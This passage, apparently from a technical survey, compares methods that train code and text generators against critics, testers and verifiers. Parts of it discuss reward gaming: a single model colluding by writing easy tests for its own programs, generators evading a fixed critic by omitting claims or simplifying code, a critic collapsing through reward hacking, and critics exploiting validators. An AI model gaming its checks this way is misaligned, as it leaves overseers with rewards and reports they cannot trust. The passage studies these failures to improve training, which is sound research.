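The verdict also depends on whether the reference solution treats "the new area" in the problem as only the added pixels or the whole new canvas. The trained critic's output supported the first reading by comparing the function to a normal drawing application. If the reference solution used the second, the generator would get its reward.

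### Code-A1: why a model should not write its own tests

RLAC's critic writes only the input of a test. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a critic to write whole tests, including the expected answer. This critic, the tester, tries to make programs written by a second model, the coder, fail. Both models start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct.

Training one model for both jobs would take less memory, but it creates a risk of *collusion*. A model that gets rewards for passing tests and also writes the tests can earn more by making them easy. Suppose the coder's reward is the share $p$ of tests that its program passes. The tester gets half its reward for writing valid tests and half for the share that the program fails. If all tests are valid, the two rewards add up to

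$$p + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

A single model that maximised this sum would score highest when every program passed. It could get 1.5 by writing tests like "the sum of 1 and 1 is 2", compared with 1.25 for tests that half-defeat the program. Two separate models don't share this incentive, because the tester loses whenever the coder passes.

This incentive is weaker under GRPO, which compares tests only with other tests. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on reward tampering but report no training run in which a single model could see its own programs, so it's unclear how much such a model would collude.

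The usual precaution is to show the tester only the problem, not the program. The tester then can't pick inputs that a particular program happens to handle, though it could still write easy tests. But this also makes the tests generic. A tester that can't see the canvas program can't target its missing copy, only mistakes that a typical program might contain. Every program for a problem also gets the same tests, whatever its faults.

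### Code-A1's training and rewards

Wang and colleagues used 9,688 difficult Python problems from a dataset called KodCode-V1, each with a reference solution. For each problem, a training step works as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the problem and one program and writes eight sets of five tests. It does this for every program.
3. The system runs each test's input on the reference solution. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If only the expected answer is wrong, it substitutes the right one and keeps the test, but the mistake still counts against the tester.
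4. The system runs each program on its new tests and on tests that earlier programs failed.
5. GRPO updates both models. The tester learns only from the program for which its eight sets earned the most varied rewards, since similar rewards contain little information.

Code-A1 clearly wasn't designed to reduce the number of checks. It could run up to 320 new tests per problem, compared with 16 in a round of RLAC. Over the whole training, it could run about 9 million, more than AceCoder-Rule.

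The tester's reward has to prevent two kinds of bad test. Rewarding only failures would encourage tests with wrong answers, and rewarding only valid tests would encourage trivial ones. Let $V$ be the share of valid tests in a set, $P_{\text{new}}$ the share of new tests that the program passes, and $P_{\text{old}}$ the share it passes among past failures. The reward is

$$R_{\text{tester}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1\right)$$

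The second term is high when the new tests are harder for the program than the old ones. If a problem has no past failures, $1 - P_{\text{new}}$ replaces this term. The coder's reward is the average of $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$, with $P_{\text{new}}$ averaged over the eight sets.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Suppose a program passes 60% of the old tests. If the tester writes five new tests, one with a wrong expected answer, and the program passes two of the five, the tester earns $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70$. Five trivial tests that are all valid and all passed earn nearly as much, 0.65. One more wrong expected answer lowers the tester's reward by 0.1, while one more failed test raises it by only 0.05, so this setting favours caution. In experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, $\alpha = 0$ made training unstable because the tester found hard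 tests mostly by luck, and $\alpha = 1$ led to trivial tests.

### The Mistake Book

Wang and colleagues call the store of past failures the *Mistake Book*. It lists the tests that programs have failed on each problem, with a count for each test. A failure raises the count by one, a pass lowers it by one, and the system removes the test when the count reaches zero. The system retrieves the tests with the highest counts for each problem.

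Without the Mistake Book, the coder could start repeating old mistakes without losing reward once the tester moves on to a new kind of bug. The book also gives the tester a fixed point of comparison, so a weak set of tests can't look good just because the program is poor. It takes effect at step 38 of 111, when training begins its second pass through the problems.

A wrong reference solution could give a test the wrong expected answer. Correct programs would keep failing that test, so its count would rise and the system would retrieve it more often. One published entry, with a count of 10, expects a function called can_rearrange_to_palindrome to return False for the string "aaa" and the number 1, even though "aaa" is already a palindrome. A rule about the number may explain this, but entries with high counts are worth checking by hand.

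### What Code-A1 gained

The table shows the average score on HumanEval Plus, MBPP Plus and BigCodeBench, based on 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model size | Untrained | Existing tests | One model in both roles, programs hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

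Code-A1 scored highest at every size, beating the next best method by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Averaging 32 attempts makes each score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change if training were repeated, and Wang and colleagues report no repeats. They describe the existing tests as human-annotated, but the tests come from KodCode-V1, which its creators call a synthetic dataset, so the results aren't clear evidence that a trained tester can replace human test writers.

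Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system in experiments with the smallest model. The tester's score in the last column is the share of its tests that are valid multiplied by the share of deliberately altered programs that they detect.

| Version | Coder's average | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Programs hidden from the tester | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |
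| Tester writes inputs only | 56.59 | 2.43 |

Hiding the programs from the tester did the most harm to the coder, whose score fell to 55.00. That is lower than the 55.88 for a single model in both roles, which couldn't see the programs either. So separate models seem to help only because they make it safe to show the tester the code.

Letting the tester write inputs without answers, as RLAC's critic does, lowered the coder's score by only 0.36 points but made the tester much worse, because its training did not reward correct answers. That matters if someone wants to later use the tester on problems without a reference solution, but much less if the aim is only to train the coder.

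The evidence that Code-A1 produces a better tester is mixed. Its 3-billion-parameter tester scored 15.29, higher than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 14.72. But the single model scored 15.09 with the programs hidden, so seeing the code added little. With five tests per program, the single model detected more altered programs than Code-A1's tester at all three sizes. Code-A1 had the higher overall score because more of its tests were valid.

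In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder on a fixed set of tests written by the trained tester. It averaged 56.75, compared with 56.23 for a coder trained on the existing tests and 56.95 for one trained with the complete system. So good tests account for most of the advantage, and writing new ones throughout training may not be necessary.

A published example has a subtler bug than the canvas program's. The task is to find all unique sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program sorts the list and moves two pointers towards each other, but it doesn't skip repeated numbers after finding a match. For the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0, it returns −2, 1, 1 twice.

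The existing tests missed this. Before training, the tester had tried four zeros, which looks like the right idea. But the program finds one match, moves both pointers inward, and stops because they meet. Five zeros would have exposed the bug. After training, six of the tester's eight tests do so, all with enough repeated numbers to produce a second match. (The other two are four zeros again and a list with only three repeated numbers.)

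### ATGen: choosing bugs that the tester misses

In Code-A1, the tester gets new bugs because the coder keeps changing. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester and uses GPT-4o-mini to supply the faulty programs.

Li and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem several times and keep a program that passes the tester's current test but fails the human-written ones. They don't ask it to hide a bug on purpose, because a deliberate bug may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. The new program replaces the old one in the training data. The system looks for a replacement for every program in the unconditional mode, but only for programs whose bug the tester has already found in the adaptive mode.

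The tester receives points for giving a correct expected answer, making the program fail, and using the right format. A failure counts only if the expected answer is correct.

Li and colleagues compared ATGen with UTGen, the method from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025). UTGen trains the tester to imitate tests that expose a fixed set of bugs, which a language model makes by altering correct programs. The table shows how often each tester exposed a bug with a correct test, on 911 faulty programs from GPT-4o-mini.

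| Tester | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed bugs | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| ATGen, unconditional | 32.4% | 34.6% |
| ATGen, adaptive | 31.0% | 37.0% |

The best version of ATGen found more than twice as many bugs as UTGen, and more than GPT-4-turbo, which found 23.4%. Most of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning. With the larger model, training on a fixed set of bugs raised detection by about 20 points, and choosing harder bugs added another 0.6 or 3.0 points, depending on the mode. Three points is 27 more bugs out of 911, and each model did better in a different mode, so the true benefit of choosing harder bugs could be smaller.

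The bugs also don't get harder indefinitely. GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn from the tester, so the system can only choose among mistakes GPT-4o-mini already makes. With up to 10 attempts per program, 17.1% of the programs in training were new ones that the tester's current test had missed. The share was 23.0% with up to 20 attempts and 23.7% with up to 30. Meanwhile, the share of the tester's expected answers that were correct fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. The inputs most likely to expose a bug are often unusual cases, and their right answers are difficult to work out.

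This trade-off favours RLAC's approach, in which the critic proposes an input and the reference solution supplies the answer. In one experiment on fixed bugs, Li and colleagues rewarded the tester for inputs that exposed a bug, whether or not its own answer was correct. When they supplied the right answers, 62.6% of its inputs exposed the bug, but with the tester's own answers only 30.1% of its tests did. A tester that will later work without a reference still has to learn to predict answers.

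Li and colleagues also used the tests to choose the best of several programs for a problem. With ten tests from ATGen, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen and 38.3% for human-written tests. ATGen's tests also gave better rewards than UTGen's for training a small coding model.

### CURE: one model without the incentive to collude

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. (The lead author is not the same Wang as for Code-A1.) To avoid collusion, CURE rewards the model's programs only for passing existing tests, so the model can't raise their scores by writing easy tests.

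For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and, without seeing them, 16 tests. The system treats a program as correct if it passes all the existing tests. If every correct program passes a new test, the reward for that test is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

For example, suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all 4 pass and 9 of the other 12 fail scores 9. A test that a correct program fails and 5 incorrect programs pass scores −5. A test that every program passes scores 0.

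This reward follows from how people use such tests. To choose among several programs, they run all of them on the same tests and take the one that passes the most. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. CURE tries to maximise

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

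This is a correct program's average lead per test over an incorrect one, assuming that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. If $\mu$ is positive, enough tests will almost always identify the correct program, even if some of them are wrong. After training, $p_{01}$ was 36.5% and $p_{00}$ was 9.1%. If 80% of tests are correct, $\mu$ is 0.49, and a correct program leads by about eight points after 16 tests. A simpler reward, based only on whether the correct programs passed, left the two rates at 42.2% and 14.7%.

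Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. Averaged over five benchmarks and both models, the share of the models' tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved rose by 5.3 points at the first attempt and by 9.0 points when the models chose among 16 programs using their own tests. The first-attempt gain could come largely from ordinary training on the existing tests, so the other two results are better evidence that training the models to write tests was useful.

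A 14-billion-parameter model was trained with tests from a 4-billion-parameter CURE model as its only reward. These tests improved the larger model about as much as existing tests did.

Wang, Yan and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter Code-A1 coder scored 70.72, while CURE's 14-billion-parameter coder scored 68.05. But Code-A1 started from a model that specialises in code and already scored 68.35, whereas CURE started from a general model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods. At writing tests, CURE's 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.30, higher than any version of Code-A1. That CURE model started from one trained to reason at length, which probably helped.

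### UTRL and the remaining need for references

UTRL, from *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains two separate models in turn, a coder and a tester that cannot see the coder's programs. The tester earns rewards for exposing faults in those programs, and the coder for passing the tester's tests. The researchers report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 tester wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, and that the coder did as well as one trained on existing tests. The coder's result only loosely matches that of Code-A1 with hidden programs, which scored 1.2 points lower than training on existing tests.

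The systems differ in what they train and what the tester can see:

| System | Models in training | Tester sees the program | Source of the coder's reward | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Coder and critic | Yes | Critic's inputs | Reference solutions |
| Code-A1 | Coder and tester | Yes | New tests and past failures | Reference solutions |
| UTRL | Coder and tester | No | Tester's tests | Reference solutions |
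| CURE | One model in both roles | No | Existing tests | Existing tests |
| ATGen | Tester only | Yes | Coder not trained | Reference solutions and human-written tests |

The requirements in the last column are easy to overlook because the papers tend to emphasise what their methods don't need. UTRL doesn't need existing tests but does need reference solutions, while CURE needs existing tests but not reference solutions. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, also points out that CURE relies on existing tests to determine which programs count as correct. If those tests miss a bug, CURE labels the faulty program correct and treats a new test that exposes the bug as a bad test.

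## Fixed critics compared with critics that keep training

In Code-A1, a coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the tester did almost as well as one whose tester kept training. If that holds more widely, a critic may not need to change while the generator trains. In RLAC, a fixed critic would save computing and memory because it needs no updates, but it would use as many checks per round as a trained one, since the same verdicts seem to train both models.

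The case for continuing to train the critic is that the generator's errors change. If the generator learns to get its dates right or leave them out, a fixed critic that mostly questions dates will keep doing so, while one that keeps training learns to look for other errors.

However, a fixed critic is more flexible than a fixed list of tests because it evaluates each new text. If it can recognize that a claim is false, it can flag the claim in the last round as well as in the first. Only its knowledge and the way it chooses among doubtful claims stay the same. If the argument is right about how much that way of choosing matters, a fixed critic's picks should become little better than random, and its generator should end up worse than one paired with a critic that keeps training.

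### Biographies: equal accuracy, fewer facts

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic using the 4B model and eight-sentence biographies. Their fixed critic was the original Qwen3-4B. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Untrained generator | With fixed critic | With trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 19.62 | 17.77 | 21.58 |
| Incorrect facts | 12.08 | 3.77 | 4.84 |
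| FactScore | 0.619 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| All facts | 31.70 | 21.54 | 26.42 |
| Facts per sentence | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The fixed critic gave the higher FactScore, but only by 0.008. That is half the standard deviation across repeated runs of the normal training, and Wu and colleagues report only one run with the fixed critic. The two are therefore too close to distinguish on FactScore, and also on the number of incorrect facts.

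The clear difference is in the number of correct facts. The generator wrote 21.6 per biography with the trained critic and 17.8 with the fixed critic, which was fewer than before training. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.31 with the trained critic and about 1 for the most variable of the other methods, so a gap of 3.8 is unlikely to be chance. For biographies, the claim that trained critics are better depends on this gap.

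Compared with the untrained model's biographies, the fixed critic's have 8.3 fewer incorrect facts and only 1.9 fewer correct ones, a trade many readers would accept. Wu and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling the fixed critic's FactScore superficial because the generator reached it by writing less. The trained critic's biographies have 3.8 more correct facts than the fixed critic's and 1.1 more incorrect ones. Whether that is better depends on how much worse an error is than an omission. Chen and colleagues used a reward that adds a bonus for detail to a measure of accuracy. Accuracy is almost the same for both critics (0.788 for the fixed critic and 0.787 for the trained one), so the reward would be higher for the trained critic with any weight on detail above about 0.01.

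It isn't clear why a fixed critic would make the text emptier. One possibility is that a generator can leave out the few kinds of claim the critic tends to question and permanently avoid its objections, whereas a critic that keeps training would learn to question the claims that remain.

### How close the fixed critic came to random picks

The critics' hit rates support the argument more directly. Wu and colleagues report that with the fixed critic, the share of proposals that passed the validator rose quickly to about 81%, which left a hit rate of about 19%. With the trained critic, the share rose slowly to about 60%, which left a hit rate of about 40%. The researchers conclude that the generator had learned to evade the fixed critic.

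The rise alone doesn't show this, because a more accurate generator passes more checks regardless of who picks the claims. Random picks would have passed about 62% of the time before training and 82% afterwards. A better measure is how far the critic beats random picks, which is its hit rate $H$ divided by the base error rate $e$, the share of all claims that are wrong:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{H}{e}$$

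A critic that picks at random has a lift of 1. The final base error rates were 17.5% with the fixed critic and 18.3% with the trained one, so the lifts were

$$\frac{0.19}{0.175} \approx 1.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.40}{0.183} \approx 2.2$$

By this calculation, the fixed critic found errors only slightly more often than chance, even though it read every biography. The trained critic found them more than twice as often as chance.

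These ratios are rough because the hit rates come from the 120 people in the training set and the error rates from the 50 in the test set. If the generator made errors in only 12% of its claims about the people in the training set, the lifts would be 1.6 and 3.3. The hit rates may also count invalid proposals (objections to something the text doesn't say) as passes. The timing is uncertain too, because Wu and colleagues give 0.6 as the level at round 16, but their chart ends at round 12 and the number of checks they report for this setting corresponds to 10 rounds. The comparison between the critics is more reliable than either ratio, because the two generators' error rates would have to differ by a factor of two to cancel out the difference between the critics.

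If the fixed critic's picks were close to random, random spot checks might give a similar result to this run, reaching the same FactScore with fewer correct facts. But the fixed critic may have picked much better than chance in the early rounds, when there were more errors to find.

### Programs: a clearer drop in hits, a smaller effect on results

In the code experiments, the fixed critic's hit rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. Each round had about 32,000 tests (2,000 problems × 8 programs × 2 tests), so the eight-point fall can't be due to chance.

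The effect on the generator is much less certain. Its HumanEval score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic, or one more problem solved, and to 93.3% with the trained one, or three more. In the run with GPT-4o's reference solutions, a trained critic did no better than the fixed one. An average over all the benchmarks would be more reliable, but Wu and colleagues give no results for the fixed critic on any benchmark but HumanEval.

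They also say that the generator escaped the fixed critic by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs. This would match the emptier biographies, but they give no figures for the programs' length or complexity.

### Telling a better generator from a weaker critic

A falling hit rate can mean that the generator is making fewer errors or that the critic is missing more of them. For programs, the hit rate is the product of two quantities:

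$$H = f \times s$$

Here $f$ is the share of programs that contain a fault, and $s$ is the probability that a test from the critic exposes a fault in a faulty program. A change in either one could lower the hit rate from 42.3% to 33.9%. If $s$ stayed at 70%, the share of faulty programs would have dropped from 60% to 48%, and training would be going well. If $f$ stayed at 60%, $s$ would have dropped from 70% to 57%, and the generator would be earning rewards for faulty programs.

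A steady hit rate is ambiguous too. The critic may be keeping up with a better generator, or it may have learned to exploit the validator, for example by proposing inputs outside the permitted range.

One way to tell whether a critic is missing faults or faults have become rarer is to save the critics and the generator's outputs from several rounds, then run different critics on the same outputs. Suppose the original critic has a hit rate of 34% on programs from round 5. If the critic trained up to round 5 gets 45% on those programs, the original critic is missing faults. If it also gets 34%, faults have probably become rarer. The comparison should include programs from the generator that trained against the original critic, since they are the most likely to contain faults that critic can't detect.

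Two critics that started as the same model can still miss the same errors, so a few outputs need a complete check. Checking every claim in 50 biographies with 27 facts each takes 1,350 checks, a little over a quarter of the checks in a round. This gives a list of every error the validator can detect in those texts, and we can count how many each critic finds. A complete check of a program is impossible, but tests from several sources, including random inputs and people, come closer than tests from one critic.

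### A frozen verifier without an answer key

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found a much larger cost of freezing. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, trains a language model on mathematics questions without an answer key or any external validator. The same model writes the answers and acts as a verifier that judges them. For each question, the method works as follows:

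1. The model answers the question 64 times. The share of its answers that match the most common one serves as a measure of confidence.
2. If the share is at least 60%, the most common answer becomes the training label, and the verifier practises on the question using that label.
3. If the share is between 40% and 60%, the most common answer becomes the label, and the verifier does nothing.
4. If the share is below 40%, the verifier tests the five most common answers eight times each by substituting them back into the problem. Among the answers it accepts more than half the time, the most common becomes the label. If there are none, the model learns nothing from the question.

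The thresholds are based on measurements of where the verifier helps. Its labels were up to about five percentage points more accurate than the most common answer at low confidence, but it added almost no accuracy at medium and high confidence.

The table gives results on AIME25, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right.

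| Qwen3-4B | First attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Trained with a frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Trained with an updated verifier | 18.2% | 47.0% |

With the frozen verifier, most of the improvement disappeared, and the model solved a narrower range of problems than before training. AIME25 has only 30 questions, but the frozen verifier gave worse results on all five benchmarks. Its error rate also rose above 35% as the generator's answers changed during training, while the updated verifier's error rate fell. This is consistent with the argument for continued training.

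Freezing the critic should do less harm in RLAC than freezing the verifier does in TTRL-CoCoV. If TTRL-CoCoV's verifier accepts a wrong answer, the model learns that answer as a label. RLAC's critic can only choose a poor claim to check, and the validator still decides whether the claim is true. In the TTRL-CoCoV experiment, the same weights write and verify, so practice at verifying may also make the model better at solving problems. Freezing the verifier removes that practice, so the results don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from an outdated verifier.

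### Tax forms: how much of the gain belongs to the verifier

A fall in missed errors raises the same question as a fall in the hit rate. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a verifier to fill in American tax forms line by line. In their method, DPA-GRPO, the generator proposes a value for a line, and the verifier either accepts it without comment or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. If the verifier objects, the generator writes a revision and chooses whether to submit that or the original.

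An answer key supplies the rewards. The verifier gets 1 for objecting to a wrong value or accepting a right one, and 0 otherwise. When the generator chooses between its two versions, it gets 1 if the chosen one is right. DPA-GRPO uses the key to score both options at each choice, including the one the model didn't take, so every decision produces a comparison to learn from. Because it checks everything, DPA-GRPO doesn't reduce the number of checks.

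During training, the share of lines with a wrong value that the verifier silently accepted fell from 55.3% to 37.2%. This is a share of all lines, so it also falls when the generator makes fewer errors. Yu and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but their other figures set limits. Lines with a correct value that the verifier accepted rose from 27.4% to 42.4%. Lines where the verifier rightly objected but the revision was also wrong, so that the generator kept its first value, rose from 9.3% to 16.6%. The remaining lines, 8.0% before and 3.8% after, could have had right or wrong first values. This gives the following ranges:

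| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with a wrong first value | 65–73% | 54–58% |
| Wrong values the verifier objected to | 14–24% | 31–35% |

Both the generator and the verifier improved. With the original verifier, the better generator alone would have reduced missed errors to between 41% and 49%. So the generator accounts for 6 to 14 points of the 18-point drop, and the verifier accounts for the rest.

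The better verifier added little to the final accuracy. On new forms, the 8B system got 57% of lines right, compared with 55% for the best method that trained only a generator. The 4B system got 53%, compared with 52%. In the 8B system, the generator's first value was correct and kept on 56% of lines, so successful corrections added only about one percentage point. That 56% includes 13 percentage points from lines where the verifier had wrongly flagged the first value as an error.

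The study shows that a verifier can improve alongside a generator, but it did not compare this verifier with a frozen one, so we cannot tell what would have happened without the updates.

### When the critic supplies the reward

The worst failure of a fixed critic comes from a less closely related case. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) trained a small model that refines the whole answer over a series of steps, usually 64, instead of writing one word after another. The model starts from random numbers and converts the refined numbers into words at the end.

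The critic estimates from a half-finished answer how likely the finished one is to be correct, but it doesn't name errors. Because the half-finished answer consists of numbers, the training algorithm can calculate how to change the generator to raise this estimate. A program checks finished answers, and only the critic is trained directly on the results.

One of the tasks was Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Before this training, the model solved 44.0% of the puzzles. The critic had already learned from the starting model's answers, and its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.93. The three versions below differ only in how much of the critic kept training.

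| Critic during the generator's training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only its small output network keeps training | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| The whole critic keeps training | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Fixed | 49.3% | 0.5% |

With the fixed critic, accuracy rose by five points and then fell almost to zero. By the end, the critic rated the answers as almost certainly right even though nearly all were wrong.

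RLAC's fixed critic can't cause this kind of collapse, because its output is never used as the reward. If the critic stops being useful, the validator checks roughly random claims, which still rewards accuracy. Han and colleagues' critic is closer to a reward model, and the collapse is a case of reward hacking. The experiment still shows that a critic that is accurate at the start can become useless later, so testing it before training isn't enough.

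It also covers a case missing from RLAC's experiments. RLAC's fixed critic for biographies had no training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training a critic from the benefit of continuing to train it. A critic trained for a few rounds and then frozen might keep much of the benefit. This failed for the flow model, but there the generator was following the critic's estimate directly.

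Han and colleagues also swapped critics during training. One critic averaged its information about the whole answer before making an estimate, and its generator reached 51.2% on Game24. The other combined separate estimates from each word position, and its generator reached 58.2%. When the researchers exchanged the critics after 250 steps, each run ended near the score previously reached with its new critic. The same test would work for RLAC. If a generator training with a fixed critic switched to a trained one halfway through, its biographies should start to regain correct facts.

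### When the generator is not in training

If the generator stays the same and the prompts are similar, its errors stay the same, so there is little reason to keep updating the critic once it is good at finding them. ATGen's results suggest that one period of training provides most of that ability, since most of its tester's improvement came from training on a fixed set of bugs.

A system can exploit a critic even when nothing is being trained. Generating several outputs and keeping the one with the fewest objections favours outputs whose errors the critic can't detect. Suppose 10% of outputs are correct and the critic exposes an error in 40% of the rest. Only about 16% of the outputs that pass are then correct, and the others contain errors the critic missed.

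*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of selection that goes too far. The generator receives a question and its answer, and writes reasoning that could have led from the question to the answer, in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models. The critic estimates whether a piece of reasoning came from a Qwen model. To evaluate the results, Wang had a separate language model rate from 0 to 1 how likely each piece was to be genuine.

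Genuine reasoning averaged 0.66 and generated reasoning 0.68. When the critic picked the best of four generated versions, the average rose to 0.82, although neither the generator nor the critic had changed. Generated text can't be more genuine than genuine reasoning, so the selected versions must have had more of some quality that both the critic and the judge treat as a sign of it.

### Preparing the critic

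A critic that trains alongside the generator may make the generator worse while the critic is still poor at finding errors. Wu and colleagues attribute the early dip in the 8B model's FactScore to this, though the dip is no larger than the standard error of a score from 50 test biographies (around 0.012).

Training the critic alone for one round beforehand would take only 4,800 checks, a sixteenth of the total for that run. The flow-model experiments suggest that this preparation can matter a great deal. Han and colleagues built their critic from a copy of the generator and trained it on about 16,000 of the starting model's Game24 answers. When they trained only the output network beforehand, not the copied generator, accuracy peaked at 51.7% and ended at 13.4%, even though the output network kept learning during the generator's training. With a critic that started from random weights, accuracy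 never rose above the original 44.0%.

### Choosing its size

A smaller critic would reduce the extra computing, but Wang found it didn't work. Within a few hundred steps, the small critic had learned shortcuts for telling generated reasoning from genuine reasoning. It still did well on examples held back from training, but the generator learned nothing from its judgements. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. Wang's brief report gives no figures and doesn't specify how much smaller the failed critic was.

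The result may not apply to critics that name specific errors. A critic that judges a whole text can rely on something as superficial as a favourite phrase, but RLAC's critic has to find a claim that the validator rejects. CURE is a counterexample for code, since tests from its small model worked well for training a much larger one. Wu and colleagues always used critics of the same size as the generator, which is a sensible default until someone tests other sizes.

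Another option is to keep a large critic but train fewer weights. Yu and colleagues gave the generator and the verifier separate LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that can be trained while the original model stays the same. They ran their experiments on a single graphics card. In the flow model, training only the critic's output network worked better than training the whole critic.

### Deciding when to update it

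RLAC updates the critic once per round, but the right frequency depends on how fast the generator changes. Han and colleagues adjust for this by measuring, at regular intervals, how often the critic ranks a random successful answer above a random failed one. If the rate is below a set level, they train the critic further before the generator's next update.

For a critic that names errors, lift could play the same role. If it fell below 1.5, for instance, the critic could train for another round while the generator's training was paused. Measuring lift requires estimating the base error rate from random checks.

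A critic that has fallen behind can still recover. It needs outputs for which some of its proposals hit and others miss. If hits are independent, the chance of this with $N$ proposals and a hit rate of $h$ is

$$1 - h^N - (1-h)^N$$

With four proposals per text, the chance of getting both hits and misses is 84% at a hit rate of 40% and 57% at 19%. So even at the end of its run, the fixed critic for biographies could have learned from more than half of the texts. Updating the critic only every few rounds might be enough, and would save computation without changing the number of checks. No experiment has compared such schedules for RLAC.

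A critic can be trained too much. If it finds an error in every output, the generator has no passing outputs to learn from. Wang stopped the initial training once the critic rated genuine reasoning at least 0.2 higher than generated reasoning.

The critic's training data can include older outputs. Han and colleagues kept the latest 16,384 half-finished answers, adding 32 at each step, so the collection covered the last 512 steps, a third to a half of a run. They consider this acceptable because the generator changes only slightly at each step. RLAC makes fewer and larger updates, so its old outputs probably stop resembling its current ones sooner.

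### Signs that the generator is writing less

FactScore and the hit rate can both look good while the generator leaves out things it should have said. In the fixed-critic run for biographies, the number of correct facts would have revealed this. When the number of sentences is fixed, facts per sentence is also a useful measure. For programs, one could track their length, how many cases they handle separately, and how often they return an empty or default result.

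A drop in the variety of a model's answers can be an earlier warning than a drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues compared training on true labels with training on the model's own most common answers, using an objective intended to keep the answers varied. With true labels, the standard deviation of answer length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words). With the model's own labels, it fell to between 400 and 650 before accuracy declined. In RLAC, a loss of variety would also reduce the number of preference pairs, because similar outputs tend to pass or fail together and so produce no pairs.

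TTRL-CoCoV counters this with a bonus for correct answers of unusual length. For an answer of length $l$, where correct answers have mean length $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the bonus is

$$0.05 \times \min\left(\frac{|l-\mu|}{\sigma},\, 2\right)$$

With the bonus, answers averaged 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, compared with about 1,000 without it, and the standard deviation was about twice as large. But the bonus rewards short answers as well as long ones, so it wouldn't stop a generator from leaving out facts. A reward for the number of correct facts, or a checklist of what the text should contain, addresses omissions directly.

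The hit rate is easiest to interpret together with the error rate of randomly chosen claims and the number of correct facts:

| Hit rate | Error rate of random claims | Correct facts per text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady or rising | The generator is improving |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The critic is missing more errors |
| Falls | Falls | Falling | The generator is leaving out risky claims |
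| Steady | Falls | Steady or rising | The critic is keeping up |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | The critic is improving or exploiting the validator |

In the last case, rechecking a sample of the critic's hits by hand would show which explanation is right.

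## Tasks without a trustworthy validator

Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories and scientific text, but in their own experiments, Wikipedia or a reference solution could always settle a dispute between the generator and the critic. If a critic objects that a character in a story forgives her brother too easily, no outside source or program can settle the matter. Another language model can only offer an opinion, and a model related to the generator may share the generator's mistakes.

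The generator can learn more from a validator's opinions when they are right more often. If a validator prefers the right answer over a wrong one with probability $a$, the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by $2a-1$, which is 0.9 at 95% accuracy but only 0.2 at 60%. A validator that always interprets a smile as happiness trains the generator to make the same mistake, however many examples it labels.

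### RLAC with a language model as its validator

The most direct test comes from the developers of a rival method. Ong and colleagues trained models to interpret people's behaviour without using labelled answers for the rewards, and adapted RLAC as one of their baselines. They used four benchmarks:

- MOSEI asks whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative.
- UR-FUNNY asks whether a video clip contains a joke.
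- IntentQA asks why someone in a video did something.
- PrefEval asks for advice that fits a preference the user revealed earlier in a conversation.

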